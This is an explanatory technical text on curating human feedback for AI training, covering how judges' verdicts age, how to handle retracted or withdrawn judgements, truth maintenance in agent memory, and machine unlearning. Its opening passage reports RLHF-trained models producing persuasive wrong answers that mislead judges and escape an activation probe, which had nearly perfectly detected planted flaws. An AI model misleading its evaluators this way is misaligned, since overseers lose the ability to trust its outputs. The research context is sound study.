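Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier study had used this method to detect almost perfectly when a model was acting on a flaw that researchers had planted. The probe did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that arose from ordinary RLHF.

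Correcting for random flips would make systematic errors worse. If 65% of judges prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a right one, a model trained in the ordinary way learns a 65% preference for the wrong answer. The corrected loss with e = 0.2 would raise this to 75%, because it counts some of the dissenting votes as misclicks. Before using the correction, a developer should check whether the judges' mistakes on questions with known answers are scattered or mostly favour the same kind of answer.

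That check has to use outputs from the current system. In the first row of the table, the judges were right about 57% of the starting model's answers but only about 42% of the trained model's. Their accuracy fell because training had changed the answers, not because they were less careful.

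## How judgements lose weight with age

A developer that tests its judges on current answers may still be training mostly on judgements from earlier years. Old judgements can become weaker evidence for several reasons, even if nobody withdraws them, and each reason needs a different remedy.

The judge's view may have changed. Someone who liked short answers last spring may now want detailed ones. The old choice would then accurately record a preference the person no longer has. To find out, the developer has to ask that person again.

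A judgement may no longer hold because the world or the AI system has changed since it was made. "Jacob Zuma" became the wrong answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" in February 2018, although no judge had made a mistake or changed their mind. A reviewer's finding that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests applies only to the version she tested. If the chatbot is updated, somebody has to test the new version, because asking her again about the old one would not help.

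The estimate of the judge's reliability may also be out of date. A judge who scored 90% in January on questions with known answers may have become careless by June. That possibility weakens the June verdicts but not the January ones, which the judge gave soon after the test. The relevant gap here is between the test and the verdict, whereas for changes in views or facts it is between the verdict and its use. A developer who discounts every record by its date will therefore overlook how long ago the judge was last tested.

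### Telling ageing from noise

In the small repeat test on ChatGPT answers, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. Noise is a much more likely explanation than ageing. Noise is present from the start and does not grow with time, so the same people would probably have disagreed with themselves about as often after ten minutes. Ageing makes agreement fall as the gap gets longer, and if it explained this result, preferences would have a half-life of about two days and a judgement would be almost worthless after a fortnight.

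A developer can separate the two by repeating some items after a short gap and others after a long one. For questions with two options, where guessing would produce 50% agreement:

remaining correlation = (2 × agreement after the long gap − 1) / (2 × agreement after the short gap − 1)

A judge's ordinary inconsistency reduces agreement above chance by the same proportion within a session and after 90 days, so it cancels out when the two are compared. If a judge choosing between two options repeats their earlier choice 68% of the time within a session and 59% after 90 days, agreement has fallen from 18 to 9 points above the 50% expected by chance. The remaining correlation is therefore 0.5, so the preference has a half-life of 90 days. If agreement is still 68% after 90 days, the preference has not aged. Telling 68% from 59% reliably takes about 450 repeated judgements at each interval. At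 one minute each and $50 an hour, all 900 would cost $750.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally careful each time and doesn't remember the first answer. Memory would raise agreement after the short gap and make noise look like ageing. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues showed six cases twice in every session and guarded against memory by shuffling the order of the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left each time.

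Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). The clearest sign of ageing came from 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median. In three of four tests, a model trained on one of their sessions made more errors on sessions further away in time. Their views may have shifted within two weeks, but growing carelessness would produce the same pattern. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting judgements when people have changed their minds and noise-robust training when the changes are random. The study lasted only days, so it can't show how much people change over months.

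AI graders need the same check. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots scored the same items repeatedly. Every model's scores jumped after a single day. One more day of news could hardly have changed the assessment of actions taken months or years earlier, and the likely cause, according to the paper, was a change in the order of the items. After 25 days, the scores for a quarter of the presidential actions had moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points with most of the models. Waiting a month changed a judgement less than switching to another chatbot did. A developer who repeats questions to people should keep the form the same, or vary it equally at every interval.

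### Formulas for old judgements

The simplest rule halves a judgement's weight at regular intervals:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of 90 days, the weight is 0.5 after 90 days, 0.25 after 180 and 0.06 after a year. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this rule into direct preference optimisation and called the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). Their method multiplies the loss on each record by an exponential weight:

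loss = sum over records of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Here T is the current time step, t is the step when the judge made the choice, and the scores come from the system's own probabilities, as in ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine a new trial with older ones. In 2000 Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

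updated belief ∝ initial belief × likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)^a

Suppose 80 of 100 judges preferred the shorter answer last year, but only 10 of 20 do now. With a = 0.25, the old result counts as 20 out of 25, and the combined share is 30 / 45, or 67%. Counting the old data in full would give 75%, and ignoring it would give 50%. NS-DPO applies the same principle to each record separately. It multiplies the record's log-likelihood by a weight, which is the same as raising the likelihood to that power.

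For a judge's track record, the usual tool is the beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online markets in 2002. It keeps a count R of good results and a count S of bad ones, and multiplies both by a forgetting factor f before adding the latest results:

R = f × old R + new good results

S = f × old S + new bad results

expected reliability = (R + 1) / (R + S + 2)

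A judge who got 90 out of 100 test questions right starts with an expected reliability of 89%. If the counts of right and wrong answers shrink by three quarters every 180 days, 22.5 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones remain after the first 180 days, and the estimate falls to 87%. After two years it would be 56%. The estimate drifts towards 50%, which treats a long-untested judge almost like someone tossing a coin. It would usually be better for it to drift towards the average reliability of all the developer's judges.

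Forgetting also prevents a record from becoming conclusive. If f is 0.9 for each new question, the two counts can't add up to more than 10, so even a judge who has never made a mistake can't score above 11/12, or about 92%.

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) applies a forgetting factor to estimates of how difficult each prompt is for a model in training, because these estimates go out of date as the model learns. On an arithmetic puzzle, performance dropped significantly without forgetting. Using only the latest feedback also made results worse and the estimates unstable. The researchers switched forgetting off for a set of mathematics problems on which training was more stable.

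Mark Glickman's Glicko system for rating chess players leaves the estimate where it is and lets its uncertainty grow. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which increases while the player is inactive:

new RD = √(old RD² + c² × number of periods missed)

A player's RD can't exceed that of a new player, usually 350. With c = 34.6, an RD of 50 grows to 120 after ten missed periods and reaches 350 after 100. The player's next result then changes their rating more than it would have if they had played recently.

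A developer could do the same with the log-odds of a judge's reliability, which are 2.20 for a judge who is right 90% of the time. If the standard deviation of the log-odds grows from 0.33 to 1.5, the expected reliability falls to about 83%, because reliability can drop much further from 90% than it can rise. Unlike the beta score, this method distinguishes a judge whose reliability is no longer known from one who is known to be mediocre.

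Sliding windows and fixed expiry dates give a judgement full weight and then none:

weight = 1 if age ≤ limit, otherwise 0

A sliding window applies one limit to the whole dataset, for example the last 120 days. With a fixed expiry date, the developer decides when each judgement lapses at the time it is recorded, so a verdict on a news summary might last a week and one on a grammar rule ten years. Anyone reading the record can check whether the date has passed. The cost is an abrupt drop, since a judgement counts fully one day and not at all the next, even if nothing has happened in between. (The expiry of a permission to act is a separate matter, which belongs with approvals.)

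### One old verdict under two rules

Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time said 180 days ago that answer A was better than answer B. If a judgement's weight halves every 90 days, this one now has a weight of 0.25. The effect of that weight depends on what it is applied to.

One option is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the weight, as in the power prior. With a weight of 0.25, the ratio falls from 9 when the verdict was fresh to 9^0.25, or about 1.73. Starting from even odds, this gives a 63% probability that A is better.

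The other option is to suppose that the truth itself may have flipped, so that B is now the better answer. A remaining correlation of 0.25 means that the truth is the same as it was with probability (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 62.5%. The verdict matches today's truth if the judge was right and nothing changed, or if the judge was wrong and the truth flipped:

0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.60

The probability is 60%, close to the 63% from the power rule. But the two rules disagree sharply when the old evidence is stronger:

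| Evidence from 180 days ago | Probability when fresh | Power rule | Truth may have flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, right 90% of the time | 90% | 63.4% | 60.0% |
| One judge, right 99.9% of the time | 99.9% | 84.9% | 62.5% |
| Ten independent judges, each right 90% of the time, all choosing A | almost 100% | 99.6% | 62.5% |

The power rule counts each old verdict as a quarter of a fresh one, so enough old verdicts add up to near-certainty about the present. This makes sense if the reasons for doubting the old verdicts are independent from judge to judge. For example, if ten people agreed in the past and each has independently had a chance to change their mind, their old agreement is still strong evidence about what most of them think now.

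The flip model assumes that one event could have made all the old verdicts wrong at once. If a thousand people correctly named Zuma as president in 2017, their answers are no better evidence of who is president now than one reliable person's answer from that year. The model also assumes that the truth flips from A to B and from B to A at the same constant rate, which is a poor description of a president who has left office and is unlikely to return.

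The power rule is therefore better for changes within individual judges, and the flip model is better for changes in the world or the AI system. A developer who uses the power rule for facts will be far too confident in old unanimous votes.

### Experiments on discounting

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on simulated changes of preference. In a simple mathematical setting, preferences stayed constant for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, then stayed constant again. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO and a version of DPO with a sliding window reached about the same final accuracy, but NS-DPO took fewer training steps. Its final accuracy was stable for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

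They then trained Llama-2-7B on three datasets with artificial dates:

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions moved gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary methods around 55% |
| One reward model labelled the earlier records and another the later ones | NS-DPO stayed above 50%, even when most labels had reversed |
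| Labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, suddenly or gradually | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points in the gradual case |

Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the trained system ranked in line with the latest labels. The largest gains, up to about 20 points, came when the change was strong and recent, so outdated records far outnumbered current ones. When there was no change, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the pattern itself made little difference.

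These results show that discounting works when most preferences reverse. They are weak evidence that it would help with a real dataset, because no person in the experiments changed their mind. NS-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the training pairs, and few real populations are likely to reverse 70% of their preferences. In the helpfulness and safety test, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know.

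Their theoretical guarantee depends on similar knowledge. To set γ, the developer has to supply an upper limit on how much preferences have changed in total. The guaranteed error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n records, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume no change. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many records instead of four times as many.

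### Measured drift in human verdicts

The best measurement of real drift comes from Arena, a site where users compare models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. Voters did not know which models had written the answers. They could pick a winner, declare a tie or say both answers were bad.

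For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The arrival of stricter users can't fully explain this, because Chen and colleagues found an increase of 1.90 points a month when they followed the same voters over time, and 2.30 when they also kept the pair of models the same. Newcomers did become harsher too, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

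Arena's data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The data also lack the text of the prompts, and users may have asked harder questions over time. But the share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-turn English prompts. The most plausible explanation is that voters' standards rose as better models appeared every few months.

Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (95% interval −1.9 to +1.9 points over 7.4 months), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, when there were few votes. A flat share doesn't prove that each person's preferences stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

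This suggests that developers need to pay more attention to ratings than to comparisons. Suppose a judge called an answer acceptable in 2023 and would reject it today. Giving the old label half its weight still moves the reward model towards accepting the answer, just less strongly. It would be better to measure how far the standard has moved and correct for it. Chen and colleagues did this for each model by estimating the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracting it from the model's results. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could get the same information by keeping a fixed set of answers and having people judge them every month.

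### Renewal at a measured rate

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that organisations should renew the evidence behind a decision according to how fast it decays, instead of once a year or on some other customary date. They illustrate the idea with a formula:

confidence = initial confidence × e^(−rate × time)

The organisation also sets a minimum confidence for each decision in advance. Rearranging the formula gives the time until renewal:

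time = ln(initial confidence / minimum confidence) / rate

An audit that gives a confidence of 0.95 with a half-life of 90 days is due for renewal after about 22 days if the minimum confidence is 0.80. If the half-life is a year, renewal is due after about 90 days. The interval is proportional to the half-life, so a developer who overestimates the half-life fourfold will wait four times as long as they should.

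Confidence here means how well the evidence supports a decision. Srivastava and Sah distinguish this from a probability. A probability shouldn't follow this formula, because it would eventually approach zero, and an old finding that a system was safe would become evidence that it was dangerous. As the finding ages, the probability should instead return to what it would have been without the finding.

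The proposal is sensible in principle, but Srivastava and Sah do not measure a decay rate. They call the exponential curve illustrative, note that real decay is often discontinuous, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework against the outcomes of real decisions. They also guess that evidence about a stable classifier might last for years, but evidence about an AI agent only weeks.

The drift studies don't give a half-life for human judgements of AI outputs either. The Arena figure of 1.71 points a month measures how fast a standard moved, and the kidney study found a slight decline over days. Repeating items after short and long gaps would give a half-life for one kind of question, although measuring a 90-day half-life would take at least several weeks. We could infer little about judgements of medical advice from an estimate for jokes.

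### Age compared with events

The strongest objection to all of these formulas is that a judgement's age often has little to do with whether it still applies. Zuma became president in May 2009. With a half-life of 90 days, a 2010 judgement that he was president would have had practically no weight by 2017, although he was still in office. The same judgement made a week before he resigned would still have had 95% of its weight on the day he left, when it became wrong.

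Discounting also reacts slowly to a sudden change. Suppose a developer collects judgements at a steady rate and a new law makes all the earlier ones wrong. With a half-life of 90 days, judgements made under the new law have only 7% of the total weight after ten days, and they take 90 days to reach 50%. When nothing changes, discounting still loses information. Three years of discounted records give an average about as precise as 260 days of records at full weight.

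Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, make a similar objection about preferences. Someone who switches from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones still cares about accuracy. If a system discounts everything it has learned about that person, it has to relearn the preference for accuracy too.

Their method, PEARL, chooses which of several models' answers to show each user and learns from the rating. It predicts each rating beforehand and keeps a running average of its prediction errors for that user. When a new error exceeds the average, PEARL raises its uncertainty about the features of the answer that produced the error, such as its length, and tries more alternatives for those features. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and uncertainty never exceeds its level before PEARL received any data. Uncertainty about unrelated features doesn't change.

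Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on 1,500 users and 21 models from PRISM, with simulated changes in some users' preferences. At a moderate level of change, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. PEARL beat sliding windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the system that always chose the highest predicted rating.

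This supports the objection that uniform discounting throws away good judgements, but PEARL's trigger is crude. It fires on about 40% of interactions, and if errors were random and followed a bell curve, about 42% would exceed the average size even if no preference had changed. Many of the "surprises" are therefore probably noise, and the method depends on large errors having much more effect than small ones.

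A developer can also watch for events outside the ratings, such as a new rule or model release. If the records carry version numbers, the developer can review only the judgements that the change affects and leave the rest at full weight.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had individual users rate chatbot conversations twice. Their browser extension, BITE, asked for a rating and asked again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants completed 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust ratings 40 times, 32 of them downwards. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. A 90-day half-life would have left that two-day-old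 rating at 98% of its weight.

The numbers are too small to show how much events matter in general. Trust was the only one of five ratings that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about 23% of the time. If most of the initial ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random changes would also tend to lower them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't ask for any second ratings without a triggering email, so we can't separate the effect of the event from ordinary inconsistency. Their interviews are more informative, since participants described revising their views after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere.

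Event-triggered review fails when nobody notices the event. BITE missed conversations on phones and anything that didn't lead to an email. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena had no single cause that a developer could have listed. A judge may also lose interest in the work slowly, without any visible event.

Judgements about facts, rules and software versions are better reviewed in response to events, because the relevant change is usually identifiable and can make a whole group of judgements wrong at once. For tastes and standards, it is better to repeat a fixed sample of judgements regularly, and the developer can then discount or recalibrate older ones by the amount of change found. Fixed expiry dates are worthwhile mainly where a missed change could do serious harm, as with a finding that a system is safe to release, because they force a recheck even if nobody has noticed a reason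 for one. Uniform discounting by age is a reasonable fallback for a dataset too large to recheck, but the half-life is then an assumption, and the developer should test whether the results change when it is doubled or halved.

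## What to undo when a judgement is withdrawn

A developer who discounts an old judgement is guessing that something may have changed. When someone revokes a judgement, the developer knows that something has changed but still has to establish what. The most reliable of the four judges in the earlier example might admit that she misread an answer, say that her taste has changed, or ask the developer to stop using her verdicts. The developer might also discover that she had been cheating. Each of these calls for a different update. (Revoking an AI agent's permission to act is a separate matter, which belongs with approvals.)

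### Four kinds of revocation

A judge retracts a judgement when she says it was already mistaken when she made it. The developer should then treat the judgement as if she had never made it and recalculate every estimate that used it, including estimates about the past.

When a judge's preference changes, the old judgement is still evidence of what they preferred at the time, for example whether last spring's assistant suited them. The developer should keep it for questions about that period and use the new judgement from the date of the change. If a judge instead reverses a verdict on a fixed fact, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct, at least one of the two verdicts was mistaken, so the developer should record a retraction followed by a new verdict.

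A judge may withdraw consent because she objects to what the company is building with her verdicts, even if she still believes every one of them is correct. The developer has to stop using them even then.

Disqualification applies to a judge rather than a single verdict. If the developer learns that a judge copied her answers from a chatbot, it should review every answer she gave during that period. Some may still be usable with a different weight.

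In the four-judge example, one judge who is right 90% of the time chose answer A, three who are each right 60% of the time chose B, and A had a 73% probability of being better. The three votes for B divide the odds by 3.375, so the result depends on the likelihood ratio that the developer now assigns to the first judge:

| What happens | Her likelihood ratio for A | Probability that A is better |
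|---|---|---|
| Her verdict stands | 9 | 73% |
| She retracts it | 1 | 23% |
| She retracts it and now says B | 1/9 | 3% |
| She withdraws consent | 1, because the developer may not use it | 23% |
| She turns out to have picked the worse answer 80% of the time | 1/4 | 7% |

A developer who adds her new verdict for B without removing the old one will get 23% instead of 3%, because the two verdicts cancel out.

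If she withdraws her consent, the developer may use only the 23% figure, although her verdict is still as good evidence as before. Withdrawals can also bias the remaining judgements. Suppose 70 of 100 people found a joke offensive, and half of those 70 later withdraw because they dislike the company. In the remaining records, 35 of 65 people were offended, or 54%, down from 70%.

Setting the ratio to 1 is a simplification for retractions too, because people are more likely to retract a wrong verdict than a right one. If this judge retracts 30% of her wrong verdicts and 2% of her right ones, a verdict for A that she later retracts has a ratio of 9 × 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.6. The retracted verdict is mild evidence for B, and the probability of A falls to 15%.

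### Effects on the other judges' weights

The 60% reliability of the other three judges is also an estimate. Suppose the developer obtained it by comparing their verdicts with the first judge's on 100 questions, including this one. If she is right 90% of the time and the judges err independently, a judge with reliability r agrees with her with probability

0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8 × r

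Each of the three agreed with her 58 times, which gives r = 60%.

One retraction hardly changes this. The three now agree with her on 58 of 99 questions, their estimated reliability rises to 60.7%, and the probability of A falls to 21% instead of 23%.

Disqualifying her can greatly change A's probability. If she had been guessing, anyone would agree with her about half the time, so the 58 agreements are no evidence of how accurate the other three judges are. If those judges are right 75% of the time, their votes put A's probability at only 4%. If they were guessing too, it is 50%. The developer has no basis for the 23% until it tests the three judges in some other way.

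A developer that has kept the individual votes can re-estimate the other judges' reliabilities without the disqualified judge's votes, which takes little computation. In a small group, however, too few judges may remain. Removing Ana from the earlier example with six comments would leave two, which is too few for Dawid and Skene's model. The developer would then need questions whose known answers did not come from her.

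### Storing conclusions with their reasons

Researchers faced the general problem in the 1970s with programs that drew long chains of conclusions from assumptions that might turn out to be false. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) proposed recording a justification for each belief. When a belief changes, the system re-evaluates every belief that depends on it. Doyle published a full account in 1979.

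Suppose a pharmacist's verdict that an answer states the wrong dose supports the label "harmful", and the label supports a decision to keep the answer out of training. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a procedure that would work as follows if she retracts:

1. Mark her verdict "out", meaning that the system no longer believes it.
2. Follow the recorded links forward to the label.
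3. If the label has another justification, such as a drug reference that gives a different dose, leave it "in" and stop.
4. Otherwise mark the label "out" as well, and continue to the decision about training.

The procedure changes markings without deleting anything, so the developer can restore the verdict if the retraction was a mistake. One reason Shapiro lists for retracting a statement is that its source wants it removed. But if someone withdraws consent, marking the verdict "out" may not be enough, because the developer would still be storing it.

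Following links can be slow in a large system, and the links can form circles. A label might rest on a dataset that rests on the same label, so each appears to support the other after the original verdict is withdrawn. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, avoided following links by storing with each conclusion the sets of assumptions sufficient for it. The label "harmful" would carry two sets, {pharmacist} and {drug reference}. After a retraction, a conclusion stands if at least one of its sets is intact, so the system doesn't have to trace a chain. As Shapiro notes, the system also keeps no record of the intermediate steps, so a developer could see whose judgements a conclusion rests on but not how it follows from them.

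These methods work better for reasons than for votes. A label that needs three of five votes has ten minimal sufficient sets, while one that needs 13 of 25 has about 5.2 million. For votes, it is much simpler to store each judge's contribution to the log-odds. In the four-judge example, removing the first judge's 2.20 lowers the total from 0.98 to −1.22, a probability of 23%. *Belief Engine* (2026), a design for simulated debates between AI agents, updates beliefs in log-odds from stored arguments. It records each argument's origin and whether it still counts, so researchers can inspect rejected arguments.

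### Belief revision

A separate line of research is about what makes a change of belief rational, regardless of the software used. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory known by their initials, AGM. It covers adding a belief, removing one (contraction), and adding one that conflicts with existing beliefs. Contraction should lose as little information as possible and give up the least important beliefs first.

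In AGM, a person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so removing a conclusion means also removing enough premises that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. If a developer believes that an answer states a wrong dose and that wrong doses are harmful, it can't stop believing that the answer is harmful without giving up one of those two beliefs, and AGM doesn't determine which. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) observes that the theory requires a ranking of beliefs but gives limited guidance on how to obtain one. It adds that AGM's operations are intractable in the worst case, so practical systems often use approximations.

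Revocation avoids much of this difficulty because somebody has already identified the judgement to remove, so the developer doesn't have to work out which of several conflicting beliefs to give up.

AGM's recovery postulate causes a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it requires that removing a belief and then reinserting it restores all the original beliefs. Suppose the developer gives up the belief that the answer is harmful, and with it the belief that the dose is wrong. A second judge then calls the answer harmful because it insults the user. Under the postulate, the belief that the dose is wrong returns too, although nobody now vouches for it. According to the same entry, recovery fails in closely related models that store a limited base of beliefs without all their consequences. Those models suit judgements better in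 this respect, because a retracted verdict should return only if someone gives it again.

The principle of minimal loss fits retractions better than withdrawals of consent. After a retraction, the developer should keep whatever has independent support. After a withdrawal of consent, it may also have to delete summaries or profiles of the judge, even where they are accurate and useful.

### Auditable memory in AI agents

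Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the notes that AI agents keep between sessions. Their system keeps retracted memories instead of deleting them, and marks each memory as active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. If an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, the system marks its old memory about the hotel as superseded, the claim based on that memory as in need of verification, and the decision that used the claim as historical. The agent can still use the old memory to answer questions about the past, which is the right treatment when someone has changed their mind.

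The full system gave 3 wrong answers on a 300-question test. Without the step that passes changes on to dependent memories, it gave 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also supplied the correct links between memories, and every case used the same short chain, so the results are weak evidence about a real archive.

If the links are correct, finding what depends on a statement is very fast. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that its system finds everything affected by a retraction in less than a microsecond, in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

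Creating the links is harder. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a language model to extract the reasons from dialogue, but the model has access to only a limited part of the memory store. *TRACE* (2026) collects possible dependencies, then checks each one. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the system may miss some dependencies. Developers can avoid most of this guesswork by recording the links when they use a judgement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that auditing and rollback fail together when systems have not recorded them from the start.

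*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends that people be able to delete the links between memories as well as the memories themselves. If a complaint is deleted but its link to a disciplinary decision remains, the link could reveal that somebody had complained.

### Judgements inside a trained network

Truth maintenance relies on storing each conclusion separately, and a neural network doesn't do this. Each training record slightly changes many of the network's parameters, and each later record changes them again, starting from the values the earlier ones left. In the earlier example, the judgement went into preference dataset 7, which trained reward model 12, which helped train assistant 4.1. Assistant 4.1 then writes new answers, judges compare them, and the results train its successor.

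The most reliable remedy is to delete the record and train again. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to make models forget data, defines exact unlearning as removing data as if they had never been used in training. Retraining on the remaining judgements doesn't quite achieve this for human feedback, because some of those judgements compare answers that assistant 4.1 wrote, and it might have written different ones had it been trained without the deleted record.

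Withdrawing a single judgement hardly justifies retraining. One judgement out of 10,000 has 0.01% of the total weight, and training twice with different random seeds would probably change the model more than removing it would. The case for retraining is much stronger when a disqualified judge supplied 2,000 of the 10,000.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) makes retraining reproducible. Its training procedure follows a fixed plan, resets the random numbers for each small batch and logs where the data came from, so a developer can replay the training without the deleted records. The developer must adopt the procedure before training begins.

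#### Sharded training

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model after each one. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the affected model, starting from the version saved before that record was added.

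With ten equal shards, deleting one record affects a tenth of the data. If records are placed at random, deleting ten would affect between six and seven shards on average, and deleting a judge's 200 votes would almost certainly affect all ten. A developer that expects to disqualify judges or receive withdrawals should therefore keep each judge's votes in one shard, which requires a persistent code for each judge.

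*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) tested SISA on three image datasets. SISA was less than 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, but it took about as long as full retraining when deletions affected every shard.

This kind of method is harder to use with language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls it rarely practical because it needs special training pipelines and much more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that every answer has to combine the outputs of all the shards' models, and that performance falls as the shards differ more. Keeping each judge's votes together could make that problem worse. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method can't be applied to a model that is already fully trained.

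SISA is more promising for reward models, since developers use them mainly during training and users don't have to wait for their scores. But correcting a reward model doesn't change the assistant, so the developer still has to train the assistant again with the new scores.

#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change without a given record, so that the developer doesn't have to refit it. For a model with one parameter, the estimate is

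change in the parameter ≈ slope of the loss on the removed record / curvature of the total loss

In the earlier example, eight of ten judges prefer answer a, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, or 1.39. Each vote for a has a slope of −0.2, and the curvature is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Removing one such vote should therefore change the gap by −0.2 / 1.6 = −0.125, to 1.26. Refitting the model to the remaining votes, seven to two, gives 1.25, which is very close to the estimate.

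The estimate is much less accurate for large deletions. If the developer removes five of the eight votes for *a*, the estimate is 0.76, or a 68% preference for *a*. The remaining votes are three to two, so the correct figures are 0.41 and 60%. A method that works for one retraction can therefore fail when the developer disqualifies a judge who cast many votes.

In a neural network, the curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, so developers have to approximate it. On two of the three image datasets, an influence-based method was 1.5 to 6.5 times faster than retraining, but on the third it was slower.

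Influence functions may be more useful for finding suspicious judgements than for removing them. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measured how individual preference records affect a reward model. The method detected complex biases among labellers and could guide non-experts towards experts' judgements. A developer could use it to decide which of a disqualified judge's verdicts to review first.

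#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had not been trained on the data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) does this for examples with unwanted effects. It first reverses the reward model's usual training step for those examples, then fine-tunes the AI system with the adjusted scores. This takes less computation than repeating all of RLHF.

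Reversing a training step doesn't restore the earlier model, because the parameters have moved since the original step. It can also overcorrect. The loss on a vote for answer a over answer b keeps rising as the model shifts towards preferring b, so a developer who raises that loss for long enough will teach the model that b is better. After a retraction, the model should have whatever preference the other judges' votes support.

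Approximate unlearning can also hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models after storing their parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding often undid the change. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. This restored 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning.

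Both tests concerned facts or text, which researchers can ask a model to reproduce. A withdrawn preference would be harder to detect, because many other votes may have taught the model the same thing. A developer that removes all of one judge's judgements should, at least once, compare the result with a reward model retrained without them, using the kinds of question where that judge differed from the others.

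### Whether the law requires a changed model

Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, including when they have withdrawn consent and the developer has no other legal ground for using the data. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

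A verdict stored under a judge's persistent code is probably the judge's personal data. In Nowak (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, and accepted that they are also information about the examiner. Replacing the judge's name with a code doesn't change this if someone can still link the code to the name.

Article 7(3) applies only when a judge's verdicts are processed on the basis of consent. A company may instead process its paid annotators' verdicts on the basis of a contract or its legitimate interests. Those annotators have no consent to withdraw, but they may have a right to object, depending on the legal basis.

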